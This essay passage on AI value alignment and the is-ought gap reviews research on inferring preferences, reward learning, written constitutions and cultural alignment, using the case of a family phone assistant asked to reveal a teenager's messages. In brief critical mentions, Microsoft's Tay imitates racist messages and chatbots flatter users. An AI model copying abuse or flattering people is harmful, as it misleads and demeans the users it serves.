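According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people understand one another because they share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The assumption that few people want to drink arsenic is an ordinary empirical belief. Assumptions about rationality are harder to classify, because calling a choice irrational seems to criticise it. But the machine may only need to know how people tend to behave, for instance that thirsty people usually drink water they believe is clean. This is a descriptive generalisation, even if nobody could establish it from behaviour alone.

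Better evidence can reduce uncertainty about what people want, but Hume's law still applies no matter how much descriptive evidence there is.

### Getting better evidence

Later work has mostly confirmed that passive observation isn't enough, while showing what could be added to it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a simple proof of the limit. Suppose the records of the villager's behaviour are identical in two possible worlds, but he prefers well water in one and spring water in the other. A method that relies only on the records must give the same answers in both worlds. If it answers "well" 70% of the time, it is right at most 30% of the time in the world where he prefers the spring. No such method can be right more than half the time in both worlds, however long the records are.

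The paper suggests that reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified limits on the possible worlds could help. For example, if the council puts up a sign about the arsenic and the villager switches to the spring, he probably wanted clean water all along. But a strange enough planner could also explain the switch, or make him say "I want to live" when he doesn't. So the new evidence helps only when combined with assumptions about how people respond to warnings and whether they are sincere. These assumptions are modest, and people make them about one another all the time.

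*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much such assumptions matter when an observer watches someone who is still learning what to do. If the observer assumes only that the learner's mistakes become negligible on average, it can work out which action she most prefers in each situation, but it generally learns nothing about how she ranks the others. If it assumes that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, according to a particular formula, it can estimate her whole reward function, with more accuracy for situations she has often been in.

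Another approach is to train the machine on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind them. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a system this way, and it learned to infer rewards from new behaviour, including very poor attempts at simulated robot tasks. They prove that, with enough data, the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour it is given, as long as new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because the training examples include the rewards, which can't be worked out from behaviour alone. But experimenters know the rewards in a robot task because they chose them, and nobody has a similar record of what the villagers want from life.

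*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) traces a further weakness in raters' choices to limited attention. Raters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good or because the difference is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

Suppose three chatbot answers explain how to make a well safe. A is long, technical and correct. B is short and mostly right. C is long, technical and dangerous. Raters can barely tell A from either of the others, so A beats each of them only 52% of the time. But B's plain warning makes C's mistake easy to spot, so B beats C 70% of the time. If raters see each pair equally often, B wins 59% of its comparisons and A wins 52%. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and a majority preferred it to each of the others.

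More ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct this ranking. Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models, and found that no single set of scores could fit the votes, even allowing for chance. Limited attention would explain this, but so might differences in voters' tastes. In a separate perception experiment, people's response times gave information about the size of a difference that their choices alone didn't. Giving raters more time or expert help might therefore be more useful than hiring more raters.

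### "Machines ought to have our values"

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that imitating people's values commits the naturalistic fallacy. In their example, someone argues that because few people tell the truth, not telling the truth is ethical. The phrase "naturalistic fallacy" is Moore's, but the error they describe is closer to a breach of Hume's law, the rule against deriving an "ought" from an "is".

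Some researchers distinguish "mimetic" alignment, which imitates people's behaviour, preferences or stated opinions, from "anchored" alignment, which ties a machine to values that are worth having for their own sake. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in well-known cases, such as when a madman with a gun asks where your spouse is.

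Kim and colleagues' clearest example of mimetic alignment is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, its replies began to resemble them, and Microsoft shut it down. A robot wheelchair that learned from pedestrians did better, learning to keep right because the people around it did. Kim and colleagues warn that it might have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned among the jostling crowds of New York.

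These examples show that imitation copies people's faults, but they don't show that anyone reasoned badly. Microsoft probably assumed that Twitter users would be worth imitating, and didn't infer that insults were right because people tweeted them. The assumption was false, but an argument with a false premise can still be valid.

Kim and colleagues consider the reply that developers can add the premise "machines ought to have our values". They accept that this would make the argument valid but object that machines would then copy people's bad behaviour, such as cheating. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* makes the same objection. Kim and colleagues also think the premise is self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in others.

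Both objections take "our values" to mean the values that people's behaviour reveals. But a man who lies to his wife may sincerely believe that lying is wrong. If "our values" means what people endorse, a machine with our values might be more honest than we are. The premise would not be self-defeating either, since people can want a machine to meet standards that they often break themselves.

The premise is still doubtful on this reading, because people have endorsed terrible things. Kim and colleagues mention that delegates to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention in 1838 voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote, and the delegates may well have meant it. A more plausible premise would be that machines ought to have the values people would endorse if they were well informed and impartial. But requiring impartiality already favours some values over others, and no record of behaviour could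 show that this premise is right.

### The specification trap

Austin Spizzirri makes a broader argument in *The Specification Trap*, which he published in December 2025 and revised in April 2026. He argues that no fixed statement of human values, whether people write it down or a machine learns it from ratings, will keep a highly capable system aligned as its abilities and surroundings change. He gives three reasons:

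- Data about what people do can't establish what ought to be done.
- Isaiah Berlin was right that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure, so no single scale can represent them all.
- An AI system changes the world it works in, so any fixed statement of values will eventually stop fitting.

He illustrates the third reason with consent. Developers might train an assistant to ask for approval before doing anything important. Users might later become so attached to it that they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant would still have their approval, but that approval may no longer be free in the way that made it worth asking for.

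Spizzirri thinks the usual remedies undermine one another. Collecting more choices doesn't help if those choices reflect conflicting values. Developers could keep the values separate, but the machine must still do one thing, and no data can determine which value should take priority. Both remedies also go out of date, and he thinks they fail once a statement of values stops responding to the practices it is supposed to govern. Regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with another. He would prefer a system that keeps revising its goals and even its moral concepts through continuing contact with people, although he admits that nobody knows whether this is possible.

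His discussion of the first reason combines two problems. He points out that a rater's choice might express a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that the click looks the same in every case. But which of these it expresses is a psychological fact that asking the rater might reveal. Even when her motives are clear, we still have to ask whether her commitment is a good one.

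Berlin's view is controversial, and it poses a problem for people as well as machines. The council must choose between a better filter and a school, even if no single scale measures the value of both. A machine that makes a defensible choice in such cases may be good enough.

The consent example is more convincing, and it supports frequent revision. But continuing contact with people doesn't guarantee improvement, as Tay's brief deployment shows. Tay couldn't revise its goals and concepts in the way Spizzirri wants. Bad influence would do more harm to a system with that ability, and he acknowledges the risk of manipulation. Telling a good revision from a bad one requires a standard, and Spizzirri admits that openness doesn't close the is-ought gap.

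### No free lunch

In *The Ethical No-Free-Lunch Principle*, Rivelli (2025) argues that a machine can't acquire a coherent ethics from data unless people make ethical choices for it. He combines Hume's gap with two further arguments, each meant to be enough by itself.

One argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning. Averaged over every conceivable problem, all learning methods do equally well, so a method that succeeds at real problems must be biased towards certain kinds of solution. Rivelli claims that people have to supply these biases and that in ethics the biases are themselves ethical. In his example, a hospital uses a model to label patients "high-risk" or "low-risk". If it reserves "high-risk" for patients with a probability of at least 0.80, it will raise few false alarms but miss more people who are seriously ill. The data may show that a patient's probability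 is 0.6, but not whether that is high enough to treat her as high-risk.

His other argument concerns what he calls the ought-is gap, the difficulty of applying general principles to particular cases. Applying them well means consulting the people affected, who have their own moral views. Rivelli accepts that this is the weakest of his three arguments, because machines that learn continuously from the world might partly overcome the difficulty.

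The hospital example is persuasive, but the theorems prove less than Rivelli claims. They imply that a successful learner needs some bias, but not that anyone chose it. The biases that help children learn a language, for example, evolved by natural selection. He also counts almost any human involvement as confirmation of his principle, including the choice of what data to use. On that reading, the principle is nearly trivial, because somebody has to build the machine. The interesting claim is that at least one of the builders' choices must be an ethical one. The hospital's threshold supports this claim better than the theorems do.

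### Learning from moral claims

Chatbots learn from text as well as from people's choices, and text is full of normative claims. A village's archive might record that everyone drinks from the well, but it might also contain the sentence "The council ought to protect the villagers from poison". A system that learns from the archive seems to have access to an "ought" as well as an "is".

Rivelli denies that this closes the is-ought gap. He argues that a language model treats "lying is wrong" as a pattern in human writing, and that the writing as a whole supports many conflicting moral theories. Without instructions from people, the model has no basis for choosing between them.

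A child learns that lying is wrong partly by hearing people say it. She needn't infer the moral claim from the descriptive fact that people make it, because she can accept the claim itself and use it as a premise. Hume's law restricts what follows from premises, not how someone comes to hold them. It is also a descriptive fact that a text contains the words "lying is wrong", but if a system that learns from the text can accept claims in anything like the way the child does, the law doesn't prevent it from reasoning to normative conclusions. If it can't, people can still use the sentences it produces as premises of their own.

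Rivelli discusses Delphi, a language model that researchers trained further on 1.7 million everyday moral judgments collected from the public. It predicted people's judgments accurately on standard tests but tended to fail in culturally unfamiliar cases, such as conflicts between individual autonomy and communal norms. Its accuracy on these tests is evidence that it could predict what people like its contributors would say, but it is evidence about right and wrong only if those people were fairly reliable moral judges.

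For the same reason, a model's agreement with common opinion adds little support to that opinion. If ten people measure a field and a machine learns to predict their measurements, its predictions don't count as an eleventh measurement. Suppose a model disapproves of leaving the well open, but would have approved if it had been trained on text expressing approval. Its disapproval is then like the belief about baobab trees that came from a pill. It may be correct, but the training doesn't show that it is.

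Text contains people's arguments, objections and reasons for changing their minds, as well as their verdicts. A system that learned from these might detect that the council promises in its rules to protect everyone but leaves out the people who drink from the well. Pointing this out would be moral criticism, and more useful than reporting a majority view. But consistency isn't enough, since Street's Caligula is perfectly consistent. At some point the system must rely on moral claims that it can't prove from anything else, as humans do. Learning from text therefore doesn't by itself turn a record of what people assert into a justified standard.

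### Giving models a values questionnaire

Researchers also test which values a finished model expresses. In 2025, for example, researchers used a Schwartz questionnaire to compare DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with Western ones. Such tests are easy to run, but the answers are hard to interpret. If one model rated power lower than another, the cause could be its training text, its raters' preferences, or the wording of the questionnaire.

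Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, quotes a warning from Khan and colleagues (2025) that narrow experiments and selective use of evidence can give "an incomplete picture" of how well models match particular cultures. A sensible precaution is to reword, reorder and translate the questionnaire's portraits, then check whether the model's answers stay the same. If they don't, a difference between two models may be due more to the questionnaire than to the models.

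Even if a model's answers were stable, they wouldn't show how it will act. A model that gives a 6 to the portrait of someone who wants to be safe might help one user plan a search of every house in the village, or just as easily help another write a protest against the searches. The villagers couldn't predict from its security score which it would do.

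## Writing human values down for a machine

A designer can tell a model what to do, even though a security score doesn't show whether the model will help with a house search. Suppose the designer writes, "You ought not to help anyone search a home without the owner's consent." This rule and the fact that an owner has refused together imply that the model ought not to help. The inference doesn't breach Hume's law, because the rule is a normative premise. The is-ought gap therefore doesn't stop people from specifying values for a machine.

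But somebody had to choose that premise. The instruction is also only a formal standard, so a machine could follow it perfectly and still do something wrong. People who have to live with the machine can fairly ask who chose its instructions and what justifies them.

### One instruction, two households

Suppose a company sells an assistant that manages a family's phones, and has instructed it to "protect the user's security". One evening, a mother asks it to show her all the messages her fifteen-year-old daughter sent that week. She has no particular reason to worry.

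The assistant gets this request in two invented households. The Carters, including the daughter, read one another's messages freely and would take a locked phone as a sign that something was wrong. The Lanes agreed when their daughter turned thirteen that her messages were private unless she was in danger.

The instruction could support either answer in either home. The "user" might be the mother, who made the request, or the daughter, who wrote the messages. "Security" might mean safety from strangers, which favors letting the mother read the messages, or safety from prying, which favors refusing. The company could try to fix this by adding more detail to the instruction.

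| Instruction | What it leaves undecided | What it imposes |
|---|---|---|
| "Protect the user's security." | Who the user is, and what she needs protection from | Very little, except that security matters |
| "Protect everyone in the family from serious harm and unjustified intrusion." | Which harms are serious, which intrusions are justified, and what to do when the two aims conflict | The idea that a child has some claim to privacy from her parents |
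| "Never show a parent the messages of a child aged 13 or over unless the child agrees or a message reveals a credible threat to someone's life. In that case, show only that message and tell the child." | Which threats are credible | A veto for the child from the age of 13, which bullying and drug use are not serious enough to override |

The second instruction at least recognises both kinds of security. But "unjustified" is a normative word, so the assistant needs some view about what justifies an intrusion. It could follow each family's customs and show the messages to Mrs Carter but not to Mrs Lane. This might please both families, but it assumes that custom is enough to justify an intrusion.

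The third instruction settles nearly every case. The Carters may not notice it at first, because their daughter will usually agree. But if she refuses after a quarrel, the assistant will take her side, and her parents can complain that a company has changed the rules of their home. The opposite rule, that parents may see everything until a child is eighteen, would help Mrs Lane break her promise.

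"Follow the family's own rules" is less neutral than it sounds, because someone has to tell the assistant what those rules are, and that will probably be the parent who set it up. Mrs Lane, for example, could leave out the agreement with her daughter.

The example illustrates the universality-meaningfulness dilemma. Both families can accept the first instruction because it determines so little, while the third determines much more but suits only one of them. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) find the same problem in Schwartz's values, which they consider a good starting point for AI but too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, two people appeal to the same value, but one defends a polluting factory because it brings the community jobs and the other opposes it because pollution harms the community.

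### Fair principles without agreement on the truth

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) is an influential attempt to deal with such disagreements. It distinguishes six things a system could be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Interests are things that are objectively good for people, such as physical security. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about interests than about which goals are rational.

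He thinks interests are still not enough. Stealing may be in my interest, and punishing an innocent scapegoat may be in a society's interest if it prevents violence, but neither fact makes the act permissible. Mrs Lane has an interest in knowing that her daughter is safe, and her daughter has an interest in keeping her friendships private, so we need a principle for weighing these interests.

Gabriel doesn't recommend looking for the true moral theory and building it into machines. Even if someone found it, he argues, reasonable people would go on disagreeing, and the machines would impose it on those who rejected it. He looks instead for a fair way to choose principles, and considers three:

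- Designers could use principles that people with different outlooks already support, such as human rights.
- They could ask what people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own moral beliefs or position in society.
- They could combine people's actual views, for example by voting.

Gabriel points out that negative human rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but don't specify which goals a system should pursue. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, offer more guidance but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. He cites a review of 84 such documents that found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them.

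The veil of ignorance does somewhat better with the phones. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a parent or a teenager would probably want both protection from predators and some privacy. This rules out the extreme policies, but it doesn't tell us whether privacy should begin at thirteen or sixteen. A vote could settle the age, but if most voters were like the Carters, they would be making the decision on the Lanes' behalf. Gabriel also points out that, according to well-known theorems, no rule can consistently combine individual rankings without violating some very mild condition of reasonableness.

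All three methods depend on a normative premise. Gabriel starts from the idea in political philosophy that people are free and equal and that nobody should simply impose their values on others. A father who believes that God gave him authority over his household may reject this. Gabriel's approach is more modest than declaring one morality true, but it isn't neutral. No fair procedure could be neutral, because any such procedure needs some account of fairness.

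He also doubts that engineers can build the technology first and add whatever values they like later. Training a system to maximise a reward suits moral theories on which people should maximise some good. It may be harder to make such a system respect rights. An assistant that maximised the Lane daughter's safety might read everything she wrote, because the next message could always reveal a danger. To respect her right to privacy, it would have to leave her messages unread even when reading one more would make her slightly safer.

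### Standards that fit a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that training a system on a single score for people's preferences suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. Preferences also change and vary with the situation. Mrs Lane may want to read the messages tonight and be glad tomorrow that she didn't. The paper proposes aligning each system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards, it argues.

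Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may learn to focus on caring for the whole patient and speaking up for them, while physicians focus on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A system trained on the pooled preferences of both groups could blur these differences and serve neither role well.

The advantage of this approach is that people only have to decide what a family's phone assistant should do, rather than define security for all of humanity. Schools make a similar decision when they set rules for when a counsellor must tell parents what a pupil has said. A bank's assistant could follow different standards.

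A role can't justify its own standards, since a torturer can be good at his role and still act wrongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have an answer to this example, because the torturer's victims have a stake in his role and would never agree to it. But that answer depends on a moral premise, the requirement of agreement, because facts about the role alone wouldn't exclude torture.

Deciding who has a stake and how much say they should have can be hard. If the company consults only its paying customers, a teenager's privacy will depend on what parents want. If teenagers have a veto, parents may never get access, even when a child is in danger. Negotiation also favours people who have the time and organisation to take part. Li warns that participatory alignment methods could worsen existing inequalities for this reason. Li also reports that a study with historically disadvantaged groups in the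 United States found differences between the rules those groups discussed and the rules developers had written.

### Constitutions and thick models of value

AI companies now often write values down in ordinary language. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this. In Constitutional AI, developed by Anthropic, a model criticises its own answers against written principles, and developers use the results to train it further. Model specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, set out guidelines for how a model should behave.

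In both cases, the company states its normative premises openly, so outsiders can dispute them. But publishing principles doesn't show that they are justified or that the model follows them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) says that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI was aligned with values, although nobody had independently evaluated the approach.

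In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) object to this approach, which they call "values-as-text", for a different reason. The text doesn't commit to any view of what values are or how they fit together, they argue, so the model has to interpret it. They associate the approach with systems that are swayed by political slogans and with automated moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. They also think developers have to keep patching vague principles when these fail in new situations.

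In their view, preferences are no better. A user may want meaningful connection with other people, but a social media platform records only that she keeps scrolling, which the company counts toward "daily active users" and then turns into revenue. Her choices look the same whether she enjoys the platform or can't stop using it.

Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which would represent people's reasons for their values and the connections between them. Suppose Mrs Lane cares about security because she fears an adult might groom her daughter online, and about privacy because she wants her daughter to learn to manage her own friendships. An assistant that knew these reasons could watch for messages from unknown adults and leave conversations with school friends alone, even in an app that didn't exist when she set the assistant up. If it knew only that she ranked security above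 privacy, it would have no basis for distinguishing the two kinds of conversation.

Recording reasons is a good idea because they carry over to new cases better than verdicts do. But ordinary text can express reasons too. A constitution could explain that privacy matters because it helps teenagers learn to run their own lives, and a capable model might apply that explanation sensibly. Edelman and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against lists of slogans. They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

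They compare thick models to a grammar, which constrains what counts as a sentence without determining what people say. Likewise, a thick model would distinguish values, such as love and responsibility, from addictions and passing fads, but leave people free to decide which values to endorse. It would also distinguish a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation.

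The comparison makes these distinctions sound more neutral than they are. If the Carter daughter starts asking for privacy, her father may call it a fad she picked up from her friends, while she may say she is growing up. Deciding who is right requires a view about what matters in a teenager's life. Asking what she would endorse on reflection may help, but this assumes that reflection gives a value its authority. Street's Caligula could reflect carefully and still endorse torture. Edelman and colleagues also describe legitimate values as those most people would recognise. This would exclude Caligula's, but majority recognition doesn't justify a value by itself.

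### Aiming at flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think alignment research has focused too much on preventing harm. They compare it to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness but much less about what makes a life go well. A chatbot can follow every safety rule and still flatter its users or distract them from what they care about. "Positive alignment" would mean building systems that support flourishing while remaining safe.

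An assistant that promotes flourishing could easily become intrusive. To avoid this, Laukkonen and colleagues want users and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. A man who wants to drink less could ask his assistant to remind him when he orders wine, while another man could choose an assistant that places the order without comment. In their terms, the first man has consented to guidance, but a company that gave everyone the same reminders would be imposing its own idea of a good life.

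This deals with generality by letting each user fill in the details, on the premise that people are entitled to shape their own lives. It works well when a decision affects only the person who makes it, but the request for the messages affects two people. If the assistant follows Mrs Lane's idea of flourishing, she will be shaping her daughter's life as well as her own. If it follows the daughter's, it may help her hide a dangerous diet that she regards as self-discipline. Letting the community decide wouldn't help, because mother and daughter belong to the same one.

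Laukkonen and colleagues reject the view that systems should satisfy even inappropriate preferences. A system that refuses to support the diet must therefore rely on some standard besides what the daughter wants. Hou and Green's five values could explain why her survival matters, but not how much of her privacy the assistant should give up to keep her alive.

### What gets lost in the writing

Critics from anthropology and related fields think these difficulties begin with the idea that human values already exist, ready to be collected and written down. Smart and colleagues examined 94 research papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 to see what "values" meant in them. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't identify the people whose values the system was supposed to follow. Smart and colleagues quote one exception,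 a paper whose method aligned a model with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

The figure for preferences partly reflects how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. They started with four influential works, most of them about training systems on human feedback, and collected highly cited papers that cited these. Such papers were likely to use preferences. The sample doesn't so easily explain why hardly any of the papers identified whose values were meant. Smart and colleagues also classified 66% of the papers' accounts of values as "thin" and only 3% as "thick", meaning grounded in a social context, but these figures are weak evidence because the annotators agreed on this question only 52.8% of the time.

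Smart and colleagues recommend treating values as things that people construct in particular social and cultural contexts. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, explains why putting such values on a common scale might distort them, and describes three kinds of distortion:

- Categorical distortion treats different kinds of things as amounts of the same thing. Nobody can replace a close friend with another person who performs the same social function.
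- Relational distortion ignores the relationships that give an act its meaning. At cockfights in Bali, men bet large sums at even odds on birds that would probably lose. This looks foolish until one learns, as Geertz did, that the bets were about loyalty and saving face.
- Temporal distortion treats values as fixed. Some also need time to unfold, as when people return a gift. Someone who repays it immediately turns it into a purchase.

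The two households show how relational distortion could affect a written rule. A rule about "parental access to messages" treats Mrs Carter and Mrs Lane as doing the same thing when they read their daughters' messages, although Mrs Carter is taking part in a family habit of openness and Mrs Lane is breaking a promise.

Schmer-Galunder also doubts that it makes sense to maximise values, even precisely defined ones. The right amount of many values depends on the situation. Courage, for example, doesn't mean taking as many risks as possible. This is a good criticism of the assistant that reads every message for the sake of safety, but it doesn't apply to an instruction that simply forbids something.

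Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, share many of these concerns but propose a better method of alignment rather than abandoning it. They want models to produce "thick outputs", a phrase modelled on Geertz's "thick description". A thin description of a wink mentions only the movement of an eyelid, which could equally be a twitch, while a thick description explains what the person meant by it. They argue that a culturally aligned model must adequately represent the relevant cultural context, produce thick outputs, and be sensitive to cultural cues in the user's request.

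They conclude that cultural alignment is a feature of particular conversations and not of a model as a whole. A high score on a test of cultural knowledge therefore proves little, and they recommend studying how people from different backgrounds actually use a system. The phone assistant would have to work out from the mother's request what reading the messages means in her home. But it would have only the mother's cues, because her daughter isn't part of the conversation. If Mrs Lane writes as though her family shares everything, the assistant may believe her.

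### Limits that hold everywhere

Writing a value down always leaves something out, but the omission doesn't always matter. Orlowski and colleagues compare a model of a culture to a flat map of the globe, which is always distorted, yet people still find their way with maps. The instruction "never help a stranger find out where a child lives" omits almost everything about the child's culture, but it is hard to see how that omission would harm the child.

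The critics' claim that values arise in particular cultures also doesn't show that each culture's values should govern the machines used there. Whether they should depends on what communities are entitled to decide. Schmer-Galunder wants affected communities to have more authority over how AI systems interpret their values. She has good reason to, since anthropologists have a history of imposing outsiders' categories on people under colonial rule. But members of a community often disagree, and somebody has to decide who speaks for it. The Carter daughter, for example, might welcome an outside rule that her parents resent.

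Schmer-Galunder also recommends that developers preserve cultural diversity and accept responsibility for effects on future generations. Her advice is for AI developers in general, whatever their own cultures think of it. This isn't inconsistent, but it means she too relies on some values that are supposed to apply across cultures.

A third household shows why such values are hard to avoid. A father asks the assistant for his daughter's messages because he suspects she has a boyfriend, and he says he will beat her if he is right. Almost everyone in their village thinks a father may do this. An assistant that understood the local meaning of his request perfectly and simply acted on it would give him the messages.

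Gabriel argues that designers may need to build in limits on oppressive or harmful practices, even those with wide local support. One such limit might be "Never give anyone information that they intend to use to injure someone," which would make the assistant refuse the father. But the village rejects the limit, so universal agreement can't justify it, and Walzer's moral minimum may not include it. The justification has to be something like Nussbaum's, that the girl's safety matters whatever her neighbours believe. This is a normative premise, and the people who write the limit should be ready to defend it as one.

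The limit would leave the Carters and the Lanes free to keep their different customs, because neither mother intends to hurt anyone. It also avoids much of the universality-meaningfulness dilemma by forbidding one narrow kind of act instead of defining security. But the assistant can't work out how to answer Mrs Lane from a few such prohibitions. It would need more detailed standards, perhaps ones that parents and teenagers had helped to negotiate, and the reasons for them.

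Firm limits can also be wrong, and a mistake in a widely used assistant would affect millions of homes at once. For example, a company might forbid its assistant to keep any secret from a parent, thinking that this protects children. The assistant would then have to tell the father in the village that his daughter had messaged a teacher for help. Spizzirri's argument that fixed statements of value go out of date is another reason to let people challenge and revise even the firmest limits, and the daughter should be able to challenge them even though she didn't buy the phone.
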